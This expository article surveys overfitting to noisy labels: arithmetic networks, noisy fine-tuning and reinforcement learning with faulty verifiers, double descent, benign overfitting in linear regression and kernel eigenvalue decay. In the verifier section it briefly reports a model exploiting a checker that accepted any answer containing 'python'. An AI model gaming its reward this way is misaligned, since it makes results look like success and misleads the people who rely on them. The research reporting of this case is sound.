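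On this task, each hidden unit learns weights that vary periodically with the numbers being added. Liu and Lu then kept only the strongest frequency in each unit of the trained networks. The filtered networks answered new sums almost perfectly, even when 80% of the training answers were wrong, and the discarded frequencies held most of the fit to the noise. The networks had learned the rule, but fitting the wrong answers made their output less accurate. In Nikolaou's terms, they had expressed noise that they could have stored without expressing.

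At lower noise rates, a network's answers on new inputs can stay accurate. Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, on 40,000 four-digit additions with 2%, 5% or 10% of the answers made wrong. At each rate, the networks learned the wrong answers but were still nearly perfect on new sums. The conjecture of Nakkiran and Bansal would predict errors on about a tenth of new sums at the highest rate, so it seems to fail here.

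Du and colleagues applied the network's output layer to its intermediate layers to see how a wrong answer arises. For mislabelled training sums, the third of the four layers gave the first digit of the true sum about half the time and the memorised wrong digit only about 10% of the time. The last layer almost always gave the memorised digit and almost never the true one. The network still computes the correct sum, then changes the answer late for the mislabelled inputs only. This is close to the spiky model of the ten-example data set. Du and colleagues expect this pattern to break down as the share of wrong answers rises. Neither arithmetic task has a true large-n limit, because both have a finite number of possible inputs.

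### Language models with wrong labels or wrong rewards

A language model learns from a large amount of other text before it is fine-tuned, or trained further on a particular task, so its error after fine-tuning depends on more than the n fine-tuning examples. Li and Sen, in *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026), compared the effects of wrong labels, grammatical errors and typing errors on three families of language model across three tasks. Wrong labels lowered performance most. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) criticises the comparison for not varying the structure of the label noise.

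The structure of the errors probably matters a good deal. In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025), fine-tuning OpenAI's gpt-4o on data with 10% incorrect answers sharply reduced both accuracy and safety. With less than half of the data correct, the model became unreliable. Subtle errors worsened the model's behaviour faster than obvious ones did. Unlike random label flips, errors in written answers can share a style or a misconception that a model can learn as a rule.

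Label noise also occurs in reinforcement learning. A language model writes several answers to a question, an automatic checker marks them, and training makes the better-marked answers more likely, but the checker sometimes makes mistakes. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B, an open 8-billion-parameter model, on 374 short Python exercises. For each question, with probability p, they inverted the test results for all the answers together.

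With correct marks, the model's average score on 90 other exercises was 0.890. The average stayed within 0.01 of that for p up to 0.2, fell by 0.02 at p = 0.3 and was much lower from p = 0.4. The small losses are less than the uncertainty. For example, the 95% interval at p = 0.2 ran from a loss of 0.029 to a gain of 0.018.

Inverting a group's marks reverses the direction in which training pushes the model. If this happens with probability p, the expected push is (1 − 2p) times the correct one, or 60% of it at p = 0.2 and 20% at p = 0.4. Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a question came up, so the model had no fixed wrong label to memorise. Repetition could average the errors out, which is closer to taking a majority vote than to interpolating.

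*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) collects results from 58 studies of faulty checkers. Some of these results appear below as percentages of test problems solved.

| Fault in the reward | Task | With fault | Without fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks inverted for 40% of questions | Mathematics | 72.0 | 75.9 |
| Random errors, mostly rejecting correct programs | Code | 16.0 | 20.8 |
| Random errors, mostly accepting wrong programs | Code | 14.6 | 20.8 |
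| Wrong answers accepted if they contain "python" | Arithmetic | 0.6 | 85.6 |

Both rows on code come from *Rate or Fate?* (2026), which trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 10,239 problems. In both rows, the false acceptance and false rejection rates add up to 0.7, which leaves a signal of 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. The paper's theory predicts that the model learns at a reduced speed when the signal is positive, doesn't learn when it is zero, and collapses when it is negative.

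Tolerance varies between models, however. The mathematics row is for Qwen2.5-7B. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size, collapsed when only 30% of the marks were inverted.

The "python" row shows a different kind of failure. The model learned to give an answer that the checker always accepts, so more training makes the result worse. Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a model can exploit an error matters more than how often the error occurs. Such a collapse would count as catastrophic in Nikolaou's sense, because the wrong answer is the same every time, but it does not come from fitting random noise.

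Fixed wrong answer keys are closer to the label noise in the image experiments. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) used a language model's own confirmed mistakes as the answer key. Performance on mathematics problems fell steadily as the share of wrong keys grew, and was 9 points lower when every key was wrong than when every key was correct.

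## Linear regression: hiding noise in many weak directions

For linear regression, unlike for deep networks, we can calculate the limit of the test error. Let the input x have d coordinates with mean zero, and let the label be θ·x plus noise of variance σ², where θ is the true weight vector. When there are more coordinates than examples, we study the shortest weight vector that fits every training label. Gradient descent finds this vector when it starts at zero.

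### The signal part and the noise part

The shortest fit also predicts a weighted sum of the training labels, so its excess risk splits in the same way as for the nearest-neighbour rule and the straight lines:

excess risk = signal part + noise cost.

The signal part is the error with clean labels. It is usually above zero because the shortest fit is a combination of the training inputs, so it recovers only the part of θ that lies in the n directions they span. The noise part is the average squared prediction, on new inputs, of the shortest fit to the noise alone.

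Suppose first that all d coordinates are independent and have variance 1. No direction is special, so the n directions of the training inputs capture on average a share n/d of the squared length of θ. The model misses the rest, so the signal part of the test error is |θ|²(1 − n/d).

If there is only one training example and its label has error e, the shortest weight vector that fits e is e·x/|x|², with squared length e²/|x|². Since |x|² is about d, label noise adds about σ²/d to the test error. The fit spreads e in small parts across all the coordinates, and on a new input these parts mostly cancel.

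Fitting the error on one of n examples must leave the predictions on the other n − 1 unchanged. The weights therefore change only along the part of that example's input that is perpendicular to all the other inputs. This part lies in a space of d − n + 1 dimensions, so its squared length is about d − n, and fitting the errors on all n examples adds about σ²n/(d − n) to the test error. For normally distributed inputs, *Two models of double descent for weak features* (Belkin, Hsu and Xu, 2019) derives the exact value, σ²n/(d − n − 1).

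When d is below n, the model is ordinary least squares. It cannot fit the noisy labels exactly, the signal part of the excess risk is zero, and the noise part is about σ²d/(n − d). Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, proved that both formulas hold for a wide range of input distributions when n and d grow in proportion. The last column of the table assumes |θ|² = 5σ², so a model that always predicts zero has an excess risk of 5σ².

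| d | Noise cost | Share of signal lost | Excess risk if \|θ\|² = 5σ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5n | σ² | 0 | σ² |
| 0.9n | 9σ² | 0 | 9σ² |
| n | infinite | 0 | infinite |
| 1.1n | 10σ² | 9% | 10.5σ² |
| 2n | σ² | 50% | 3.5σ² |
| 10n | 0.11σ² | 90% | 4.6σ² |
| 100n | 0.01σ² | 99% | 4.96σ² |

### The peak at d = n

At d = n, the part of each input perpendicular to the other inputs has only one dimension, and its length is often close to zero. Fitting even a small label error then requires very large weights. With one example and one coordinate, the learned weight is θ + e/x, where θ is the true weight, e is the label error and x is the input. If x is 0.01, an error of 0.1 moves the weight by 10. For normally distributed inputs, the average of 1/x² is infinite, and so is the model's expected risk for every d from n − 1 to n + 1.

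A learning procedure that always uses d = n coordinates therefore overfits catastrophically. So does one that uses d = n + 2, because its error from noise is exactly nσ² for normally distributed inputs and grows with every added example. With d = 2n the overfitting is tempered.

As d grows at a fixed n, the test error can fall, rise to a peak at d = n and fall again. Mikhail Belkin and colleagues named this curve "double descent" in 2019, but others had seen the peak from 1989 onwards. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) credits Robert Duin with the first such curves on real data, for a classifier based on minimum-norm regression. The peak also appears when d is fixed and n grows. With d = 1,000, noise adds about σ² to the test error at 500 examples, 9σ² at 900 and σ² again at 2,000, so adding data can temporarily make predictions worse.

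With equal variances, the test error has one peak. *The Zero Pattern of a Design Matrix Drives Multiple Descent* (2026) reviews work finding that if the input variances fall into several well-separated levels, the error can peak once for each level as the model becomes able to learn it. A ridge penalty keeps the error from blowing up, because it stops the weights from growing to fit the last bit of noise. Hastie and colleagues found that with equal variances the best ridge penalty beats the exact fit at every ratio of d to n.

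### Why large d alone does not help

In the table, the error from noise falls towards zero as d grows past n, but the excess risk does not. At d = 100n, noise adds almost nothing to the test error, but the model has also lost 99% of the signal and its predictions are close to zero everywhere. With equal variances, the shortest fit spreads signal and noise over all the coordinates in the same way, and nothing in the training inputs distinguishes the two. If |θ|² is no larger than σ², the interpolating model has a higher test error than always predicting zero, for every d above n.

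A model with large d can look better than it is when compared with small models that lack useful coordinates. Belkin, Hsu and Xu considered a label that depends on 100 coordinates, with 40 examples, |θ|² = 1 and σ² = 0.04. If the modeller adds coordinates in random order, the test error is 1.04 with none of them, rises to the peak, and falls to its lowest value, 0.67, with all 100. If instead the squared true weights fall like 1/j² and the modeller adds the most important coordinates first, the same formula gives the lowest error, about 0.12, with 14 coordinates.

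A modeller rarely knows that order, but the training method can do some of the selecting. *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms* (Ghosh, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies classification with d below n, when only s of the d coordinates matter. Any method that treats all directions alike, such as gradient descent on a linear model, has an excess risk of at least order (d − 1)/n. If each weight is instead written as a product of two parameters, gradient descent favours solutions with few large weights, and its excess risk is at most of order s log d/n.

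### Ten strong directions and 100,000 weak ones

Gradient descent on a linear model can still overfit benignly if the signal lies in a few strong input directions and the model can fit the noise using many weak ones. Suppose ten coordinates have variance 1 and another 100,000 have variance 0.0001. Apart from noise, the label depends only on the ten strong coordinates, and there are 1,000 training examples.

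The shortest fit depends on the inner products between training inputs. If G is the n × n table of these inner products, X the matrix whose rows are the inputs and y the list of labels, then the weights are

shortest fit: Xᵀ G⁻¹ y,  ridge regression with penalty c: Xᵀ (G + cI)⁻¹ y,

where I is the identity matrix. Ridge regression adds c to every diagonal entry of G.

The weak coordinates have almost the same effect. The inner product of one input's weak part with itself is about 100,000 × 0.0001 = 10. For two different inputs, the terms of the inner product have random signs and mostly cancel, so its size is only about √100,000 × 0.0001 = 0.03. The weak coordinates therefore add roughly 10 to each diagonal entry of G and almost nothing elsewhere, so the strong coordinates are fitted as if by ridge regression with a penalty of 10. Over 1,000 examples, the squared values of a strong coordinate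 add up to about 1,000, so this penalty shrinks the strong weights by only 10/1,010, or about 1%.

A ridge fit on the ten strong coordinates cannot reproduce 1,000 noisy labels. It leaves a residual at each training example, and the weak coordinates fit these residuals, which are mostly noise. Each example has its own random pattern of weak coordinates, so the model can correct one prediction with almost no effect on the others. A new input's weak coordinates overlap with each training example's pattern by about 0.03, compared with 10 for the pattern's overlap with itself, a ratio of 1 to 316. Each residual therefore adds a variance of about σ²/100,000 to the new prediction, and all 1,000 add 0.01σ². Estimating the ten strong weights from 1,000 examples adds another 10σ²/1,000 = 0.01σ², as in ordinary regression. In total, the noise adds about 0.02σ² to the test error.

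This model resembles the spiky model of the ten-example data set. The weak coordinates add the whole residual at a training input and almost nothing at a typical new input.

The penalty is harmless only if the variance of the weak coordinates is small enough. The next table changes only that variance. Its values follow from the general large-n formulas of Hastie and colleagues.

| Variance of each weak coordinate | Effective ridge penalty | Signal lost | Noise cost |
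|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 10 | 0.01% | 0.020σ² |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 25% | 0.013σ² |
| 1 | 100,000 | 99% | 0.010σ² |

The last row is the equal-variance case again. A larger penalty lowers the noise cost a little and destroys the signal.

Inputs with a few strong directions arise naturally when every coordinate is a noisy measurement of the same few hidden quantities, a case Hastie and colleagues studied. With ten hidden quantities and 100,000 coordinates, each a mixture of those quantities with variance 1 plus independent noise with variance 1, the ten strong directions have a variance of about 10,000 and the others a variance of 1. This is the same ratio as in the first row of the table. The strong variance grows in proportion to d, so the signal is not lost as coordinates are added. Hastie and colleagues found settings of this kind in which the error keeps falling as d grows beyond n and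 the best ridge penalty at large d is zero.

### Effective ranks and the cut-off k*

In real data the variances do not fall neatly into two groups. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out the noise cost for any sequence of variances. We first rotate the coordinates so that they are uncorrelated, and sort their variances as λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ λ₃ and so on. These are the eigenvalues of the input's covariance matrix. For any k, we call the first k directions strong and the rest the tail. Two numbers describe how many directions the tail effectively has:

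r_k = (sum of λᵢ for i > k) / λ_{k+1}

R_k = (sum of λᵢ for i > k)² / (sum of λᵢ² for i > k).

If the tail consists of m equal variances, both effective ranks are m. Unequal variances make them smaller than the number of directions. For example, one variance of 1 and 10,000 variances of 0.001 add up to 11, so r₀ is 11 and R₀ is 121/1.01, or about 120. In general, R_k lies between r_k and r_k².

The cut-off k* is the smallest k for which r_k ≥ bn, where b is a constant that depends only on the shape of the input distribution. This condition makes the tail act like a ridge penalty. The tail's contribution to the table G has diagonal entries of about T, the sum of the tail variances. Bartlett and colleagues showed that once r_k is large enough compared with n, all n eigenvalues of this contribution equal T up to a constant factor. If r_k is too small, a few directions dominate the tail, and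 the penalty is strong for some combinations of examples and weak for others.

With a tail that acts as a penalty of size T, the noise cost follows in two steps. The strong directions are estimated as in ordinary regression, at a cost of σ²/n each, or σ²k*/n together. In a tail direction with variance λᵢ, the noise in n labels gives the learned weight a variance of about nλᵢσ²/T². An error in that weight matters in proportion to λᵢ, so the cost is nλᵢ²σ²/T². Summing over the tail gives σ²n/R_{k*}. The theorem states that, up to constant factors above and below,

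noise cost ≈ σ² (k*/n + n/R_{k*}),

as long as k* is below a certain fraction of n. If it is not, the excess risk stays above a constant multiple of σ².

In the example with ten strong directions, r₀ is (10 + 10)/1 = 20, far below n = 1,000. The effective rank falls to 11 at k = 9, then jumps to 100,000 at k = 10. The cut-off is therefore k* = 10, and the formula gives σ²(10/1,000 + 1,000/100,000) = 0.02σ². For normally distributed inputs with d = n equal variances, no k satisfies the condition, which agrees with the peak in test error at d = n.

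Benign overfitting therefore needs far more directions than examples, and most of those directions must be weak and have similar variance. If the number of directions is only a few times n, n/R_{k*} cannot be small. Zhou and colleagues use the same ranks to bound their cost of overfitting, and the bound does not depend on θ.

The signal part does depend on θ. The first theorem controlled it by requiring r₀/n, which is 20/1,000 in the example, to go to zero. *Benign overfitting in ridge regression* (Tsigler and Bartlett, 2020) gave a sharper account, and its main upper bound does not assume that the rotated coordinates are independent. The model loses the signal in the tail directions. For a strong direction with variance λᵢ and true weight θᵢ, the loss is of order θᵢ²T²/(n²λᵢ), which is small if T is much smaller than nλᵢ.

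An explicit ridge penalty adds to T in these formulas. When T is already too large, as in the second row of the table above, a negative penalty can improve predictions by cancelling part of it. Tsigler and Bartlett proved that this helps when the noise is small, the tail is very long and only a few directions are strong. With a negative penalty, however, the model no longer fits the labels exactly.

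### A narrow target when the variances are fixed

So far the variances could change with n. Now suppose the input distribution stays the same as n grows. The model can then interpolate at every n only if there are infinitely many directions. The variances must have a finite sum, or the penalty T would be infinite. The variances must also decay slowly, or the tail would have too few effective directions.

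Few spectra meet both requirements. If λᵢ = 1/i^α with α > 1, the tail sum beyond k is about k^(1−α)/(α − 1), so r_k is about k/(α − 1). Then r_k ≥ bn requires k proportional to n, so k*/n does not go to zero. Under this theorem, overfitting is therefore never benign for such power laws, which are the usual case for kernels. Bartlett and colleagues proved that variances of the form 1/(i^α ln^β(i + 1)) give benign overfitting only if α = 1 and β > 1.

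Even then, the test error approaches the Bayes risk slowly, at about the same rate as for the inverse-distance average at β = d. For β = 2, r_k is about k ln k. Taking b = 1, the cut-off k* is about 190 at n = 1,000 and 88,000 at n = 1,000,000, so k*/n falls only from 0.19 to 0.09. The second term, n/R_{k*}, is about the same size as k*/n.

Benign overfitting can occur under much broader conditions when the dimension is finite but grows faster than n. Bartlett and colleagues consider variances that fall exponentially, plus a small equal amount ε in each of d directions, as independent measurement noise would add. Overfitting is then benign exactly when d grows faster than n and the total added variance εd is small compared with n, but not exponentially small. If εd is too small, it barely penalizes the exponentially decaying directions, so more of them count as strong and the test error from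 noise gains a term of order σ² ln(n/(εd))/n. Bartlett and colleagues regard a finite dimension that grows faster than n as the more typical setting for benign overfitting.

### Other norms and other input distributions

The results above concern the weight vector with the smallest ordinary length, or ℓ₂ norm. Training algorithms other than gradient descent can favour solutions that are small in a different norm. Adam, a standard algorithm for training neural networks, tends in some settings towards the fit whose largest absolute weight is smallest. The usual family of norms is ℓ_p, defined as the p-th root of the sum of |wⱼ|^p. It gives ordinary length for p = 2, the sum of absolute weights for p = 1 and the largest absolute weight for p = ∞. Until recently, results for norms other than ℓ₂ mostly required normally distributed inputs.

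In September 2026, Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions*, removed that requirement for every p above 1. They assume independent coordinates and noise with tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution. As in the worked example, a block of S strong coordinates carries the signal, and N weak coordinates with common variance v take up the noise. With q = p/(p − 1), overfitting is benign if S is much smaller than n and

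v N^(2/q) S^max(2/p − 1, 0) ≪ n ≪ N^min(2/q, 1),

where ≪ means "much smaller than" and hides logarithmic factors. For p = 2 this reads vN ≪ n ≪ N. The total weak variance must be far below the number of examples, which in turn must be far below the number of weak coordinates. In the worked example these three numbers are 10, 1,000 and 100,000. In this setting the condition agrees with the one from Bartlett and colleagues, which is necessary as well as sufficient. For other norms it is only sufficient.

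The choice of norm changes both sides of the condition. For p = ∞, the left side becomes vN², so with 1,000 examples and N = 100,000 weak coordinates, the weak variance v must be far below 10⁻⁷, compared with 10⁻² for p = 2. As p approaches 1, the right side becomes harder to satisfy. With 1,000 examples, N must far exceed about 32,000 for p = 1.5 and about 3 × 10¹⁶ for p = 1.1.

The proof extends the ridge argument. For any choice of the strong weights, the weak coordinates have to fit the residuals. Barzilai and Shamir show that the smallest norm needed to fit them is nearly proportional to the square root of the sum of squared residuals, so minimising the total norm amounts to choosing the strong weights by least squares. The same reasoning covers norms outside the ℓ_p family that meet two technical conditions.

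For p = 1 the argument fails, and the outcome depends on the input distribution. With normally distributed inputs of equal variance, noise adds about σ²/ln(d/n) to the excess risk of the ℓ₁ fit, an amount that goes to zero very slowly as d/n grows. Barzilai and Shamir instead used a suitable noise distribution and inputs whose coordinates each have a fixed size and a sign chosen by coin flip. With probability at least 1/5, the excess risk is then at least σ² ln(n)/9, which grows without bound as n increases.

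The difference comes from how the weak coordinates fit the residuals. With enough coin-flip coordinates, every pattern of signs across the n examples occurs in some coordinate, and the smallest ℓ₁ norm that fits the residuals depends only on the largest residual. Minimizing the norm therefore means choosing the strong weight to make the largest residual small, so a few extreme labels determine that weight. The construction needs more than 2n·2ⁿ coordinates, about 64 billion for 30 examples, so it is not evidence of failure at ordinary sizes. But normally distributed inputs with the same variances and dimension would still give benign overfitting, so the variances alone do not determine the outcome for this norm.

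*Benign Overfitting Property of the Minimum ℓ_q-norm Interpolant Estimator in Regression Problem* (Adamczak, Lecué and colleagues, October 2026) gives bounds for all p strictly between 1 and infinity by a different method. One version needs only mild conditions on the moments of the inputs, so it also covers some distributions with heavier tails than Barzilai and Shamir allow.

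## Kernel regression: how eigenvalue decay decides the outcome

For a fixed input distribution, the theorem of Bartlett and colleagues rules out benign overfitting when the variances follow a power law, but it does not give the size of the remaining error. Mallinar and colleagues calculated that error for kernel regression, where power laws are usual, and found that overfitting can be benign, tempered or catastrophic.

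### Predicting from similarities

Kernel regression starts from a function K(x, x′), the kernel, which measures how similar two inputs are. Two common choices are

Laplace kernel: K(x, x′) = e^(−|x − x′|/w),  Gaussian kernel: K(x, x′) = e^(−|x − x′|²/w²).

The bandwidth w sets the distance over which inputs count as similar. Both kernels equal 1 at x = x′, where the Laplace kernel has a sharp peak and the Gaussian kernel has a smooth top.

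Let G be the n × n table of similarities between the training inputs, k(x) the list of similarities between a new input x and each training input, and y the list of labels. The prediction is

f(x) = k(x)ᵀ (G + cI)⁻¹ y,

where c is the ridge penalty. With c = 0 the model fits every label exactly, because at a training input k(x) is a row of G.

Suppose there are two training inputs, 0 and 1, with labels 1 and 0. For the Laplace kernel with w = 1, the similarity between them is 0.368. The weights are then 1.16 and −0.43, and the prediction at 0.5 is 0.44. With w = 10, the prediction there is 0.499, close to the 0.5 given by a straight line between the two points.

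Kernel regression is also linear regression with infinitely many coordinates. For a given kernel and input distribution, we can write

K(x, x′) = λ₁φ₁(x)φ₁(x′) + λ₂φ₂(x)φ₂(x′) + ...,

where the functions φᵢ are uncorrelated and each has an average square of 1. They are the kernel's eigenfunctions, and λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ ... are its eigenvalues. Averaging K(x, x′)φᵢ(x′) over all inputs x′ gives back λᵢφᵢ(x). The kernel is thus the inner product of two lists of coordinates √λᵢ φᵢ(x), and the variance of each coordinate is λᵢ. Ridgeless kernel regression finds the shortest weight vector on these coordinates, as in the previous section.

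For inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, the kernel min(x, x′) has eigenfunctions √2 sin((2i − 1)πx/2) and eigenvalues 4/((2i − 1)²π²), for i = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The first three eigenvalues are 0.405, 0.045 and 0.016. The eigenvalues fall like 1/i² as the frequency of the sine waves rises. Low-frequency waves therefore account for most of the eigenvalue total, and the model learns them from few examples.

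### Very wide networks

Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler showed in 2018 that kernel regression also describes the training of very wide neural networks. The wider a network is, the less gradient descent has to change each weight to fit the data. If W is the list of initial weights and u the list of changes, the output for a wide enough network is nearly linear in u:

f(x; W + u) ≈ f(x; W) + ∇f(x; W)·u,

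where ∇f lists the derivatives of the output with respect to each weight. This is a linear model whose coordinates are the entries of ∇f(x; W). The inner product of ∇f(x; W) and ∇f(x′; W) is the neural tangent kernel. Gradient descent starts at u = 0 and finds the shortest u that fits the labels, so a network of infinite width that trains for an infinite time performs ridgeless kernel regression with this kernel. Networks of ordinary width also change their features during training, which the kernel leaves out.

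### A formula for the test error

Between 2020 and 2021, several groups derived equivalent formulas for the test error of kernel regression, using methods from statistical physics and random matrix theory. Mallinar and colleagues used the version by James Simon and colleagues. Write the true function as a sum of eigenfunctions with coefficients vᵢ. Then

test error ≈ E₀ × (Σ (1 − Lᵢ)² vᵢ² + σ²),

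Lᵢ = λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ),  E₀ = n/(n − Σ Lᵢ²),

and κ is the number for which Σ Lᵢ + c/κ = n.

Lᵢ is the learnability of pattern i, the share of that pattern that the model recovers from n examples. It is close to 1 if λᵢ is far above the threshold κ, one half if λᵢ = κ, and close to 0 if λᵢ is far below κ. Without a ridge penalty, the condition on κ makes the learnabilities add up to exactly n, the equivalent of one fully learned pattern per example. A ridge penalty reduces this total by c/κ and raises the threshold.

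The sum in the first formula is the part of the true function that the model misses. The factor E₀ multiplies both this missing part and the label noise, because the model fits both and has no way to separate them. The formula gives the error measured against noisy test labels.

We can check the formula on linear regression with d = 2n coordinates of equal variance. All 2n learnabilities are equal and add up to n, so each is 1/2. Their squares add up to n/2, so E₀ = 2. Noise therefore adds σ² to the excess risk, and the model loses 2 × (1/2)² = 1/2 of the signal. Both values match the table in the previous section.

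### Three kinds of eigenvalue decay

Suppose the kernel and the input distribution stay fixed as n grows. Since Lᵢ is at most λᵢ/κ, the condition on κ implies that κ is at most (Σλᵢ + c)/n. The sum of the eigenvalues is finite, so κ goes to zero and the learnability of every fixed pattern with a nonzero eigenvalue goes to 1. If the true function contains only such patterns, the missing part of it vanishes. The remaining test error comes from the noise and tends to σ² times the limit of E₀.

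Without a ridge penalty, Σ Lᵢ = n, so we can also write

E₀ = n / Σ Lᵢ(1 − Lᵢ).

Each term Lᵢ(1 − Lᵢ) is near zero when the model has learned pattern i completely or not at all. Noise therefore does little harm when the model fits it with a very large number of weakly learned patterns, and much more when few patterns are partly learned.

A ridge penalty c > 0 makes the fit benign because it keeps κ at or above c/n. Eigenvalues with a finite sum must fall faster than 1/i, so the number of eigenvalues above c/n, divided by n, goes to zero. The sum of the squared learnabilities divided by n then also goes to zero, and E₀ goes to 1. With eigenvalues 1/i² and c = 1, for example, the formula gives a noise cost of 0.024σ² at a thousand examples and 0.0008σ² at a million. But a model with a ridge penalty does not fit the noisy labels exactly, so this does not count as benign overfitting.

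Eigenvalues that are barely summable, such as λᵢ = 1/(i ln^β i) with β > 1, have the same effect without a ridge. The eigenvalues beyond the n-th add up to about 1/((β − 1) ln^(β−1) n), and the learnabilities of their patterns cannot add up to more than n. So κ must be at least of order 1/(n ln^(β−1) n), which exceeds λₙ by a factor of order ln n. Even the n-th pattern is therefore far below the threshold, and most of the fit to the noise goes into weak patterns. Mallinar and colleagues recover the condition that Bartlett and colleagues found for linear regression, but know of no standard kernel with such slow decay in finite dimension and leave finding one in closed form as an open problem.

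For power laws λᵢ = i^(−α) with α > 1, the learnability is Lᵢ = 1/(1 + κi^α). It falls steadily with i, so we can replace the sum over i by an integral with an error of at most 1, which is negligible for large n. Substituting x = κ^(1/α) i gives

n = ∫ di/(1 + κi^α) = κ^(−1/α) A,  with A = ∫ dx/(1 + x^α) = (π/α)/sin(π/α),

where both integrals run from 0 to infinity. The threshold is therefore κ = (A/n)^α.

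To find E₀ we need the integral of L(1 − L). Differentiating L with respect to i gives

L(1 − L) = −(i/α) dL/di.

Integration by parts then shows that the integral of L(1 − L) equals 1/α times the integral of L, or n/α. Hence E₀ = α, the test error tends to ασ², and the excess risk tends to (α − 1)σ². The constant A cancels. Mallinar and colleagues computed both integrals explicitly and remarked that such a simple result suggested a shorter derivation.

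For α = 1.5, A is 2.418. With 1,000 examples, the threshold κ is about 0.00012.

| Pattern i | Eigenvalue | Learnability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9999 |
| 10 | 0.032 | 0.996 |
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.89 |
| 413 | 0.00012 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.000032 | 0.21 |
| 10,000 | 0.000001 | 0.008 |

The patterns beyond the thousandth account for about half of the total learnability. The squared learnabilities add up to 1,000/3, so E₀ = 1,000/667 = 1.5 and the excess risk is 0.5σ². With a million examples, each learnability in the table belongs to a pattern with a thousand times the index. E₀ stays the same, so the overfitting is tempered.

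If the eigenvalues decay faster than any power, the transition from learned to unlearned patterns is so sharp that the error from noise diverges as n grows. With λᵢ = e^(−i) and 1,000 examples, pattern 990 has a learnability of 0.99997 and pattern 1,010 has one of 0.00007. The terms L(1 − L) sum to about 1 for every n, so E₀ is about n, and noise adds roughly 1,000σ² to the test error at 1,000 examples. The model behaves almost as if it had exactly n coordinates, which is where the test error of linear regression peaks. If the decay is slower than exponential but still faster than any power, E₀ grows more slowly but still diverges. For the eigenvalues i^(−ln i), which Mallinar and colleagues use as their borderline case, E₀ grows roughly like 2 ln n, from about 14 at a thousand examples to 28 at a million.

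Mallinar and colleagues proved these limits for the formula itself. They expect every decay slower than all powers with α > 1 to be benign and every decay faster than all powers to be catastrophic, but they did not fully prove this rule.

### Laplace, ReLU and Gaussian kernels

How fast a kernel's eigenvalues decay depends on the kernel's smoothness and the dimension of the data. On a d-dimensional surface, there are about m^d wave patterns with frequency up to m, so the i-th pattern has a frequency of about i^(1/d). The Laplace kernel has a sharp peak, so its weight on patterns of frequency m falls like m^(−(d+1)), which gives eigenvalues proportional to i^(−(d+1)/d). The smooth Gaussian kernel's weight falls like e^(−m²), which gives eigenvalues of about e^(−i^(2/d)).

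The eigenvalues of the Laplace kernel therefore follow a power law with α = (d + 1)/d, where d is the dimension of the surface on which the data lie. The formula predicts an excess risk of σ²/d, which falls from σ² for d = 1 to σ²/10 for d = 10. The bandwidth does not change the exponent, so it does not affect the limit. For photographs, d may be much smaller than the number of pixels.

The prediction also covers fully connected ReLU networks, whose units output zero for negative inputs and the input itself for positive ones. When the inputs lie on a sphere, the eigenvalues of such a network's tangent kernel decay at the same rate as those of the Laplace kernel, so in the infinite-width limit its noise profile should be a straight line with slope 1/d. In the classification experiments with image networks, the slope was close to one, and Mallinar and colleagues suggest that regression and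 classification differ in their sensitivity to noise.

Ridgeless regression with the Gaussian kernel overfits catastrophically in any fixed dimension d, but the sample size at which this becomes visible depends strongly on d. If the eigenvalues were exactly e^(−i^(2/d)), E₀ would grow roughly like (2/d)n^(2/d). With a million examples, this is a million for d = 2 but only about 3 for d = 10, which is consistent with the late divergence that Mallinar and colleagues saw in high-dimensional experiments.

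A network's activation function, the operation each unit applies to its input, can also change the outcome. Almost any kernel on a sphere, including the Gaussian kernel, is the tangent kernel of a wide network with a suitable activation function. Some very wide networks would therefore overfit catastrophically.

### Checks on synthetic data

Mallinar and colleagues ran three sets of experiments to check these predictions. In one, they built artificial kernels from 10,000 random Gaussian features with eigenvalues exactly i^(−α), and used noise of variance 1. As n grew to about 1,000, the test error approached α for each exponent they tried. This confirms the calculation but doesn't test the formula's main assumption, because the features were Gaussian by construction.

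Another experiment used real kernels, with inputs spread evenly over spheres of several dimensions. The labels were pure noise, so the best prediction was zero everywhere. With a ridge penalty of 0.1, the error of the Gaussian kernel fell towards zero as n grew. Without the penalty, the error of the Laplace kernel levelled off, and that of the Gaussian kernel eventually rose.

In experiments, the limiting error of the Laplace kernel fell in proportion to 1/d, where d is the dimension, as predicted. The data did not show whether the limit is exactly σ²/d or σ²/d times a constant smaller than 1.

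### The discrepancy in one dimension

For d = 1 we can calculate the constant by hand. On a line, the squared norm for the Laplace kernel is, up to a constant factor, ∫(f′² + f²/w²). *Deep learning*, by Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin, compares the smallest-norm fit to a rope hanging from nails at the training points. At any fixed bandwidth w, the gaps between nails are small compared with w once n is large enough. The f² term then hardly matters, and the rope is nearly straight between neighboring nails.

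The Laplace kernel therefore tends to straight-line interpolation, for which noise adds 2σ²/3 to the test error. The formula predicts σ², because the eigenvalues fall like 1/i². The kernel min(x, x′) gives the same discrepancy without taking a bandwidth limit. Its ridgeless fit joins the training points with exact straight lines, and its eigenvalues follow a known power law with α = 2. The formula correctly classifies both kernels as tempered, but it overstates the error from noise by 50%.

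The cause is that all derivations of the formula replace the values φ₁(x), φ₂(x) and so on with independent Gaussian random numbers, or make an equivalent approximation. For this reason, Moritz Haas and colleagues describe the three-way classification as heuristic in *Mind the spikes* (2023). The values of actual eigenfunctions are not independent. For the kernel min(x, x′), they are all sines of multiples of x, so φ₁(x) determines all the others.

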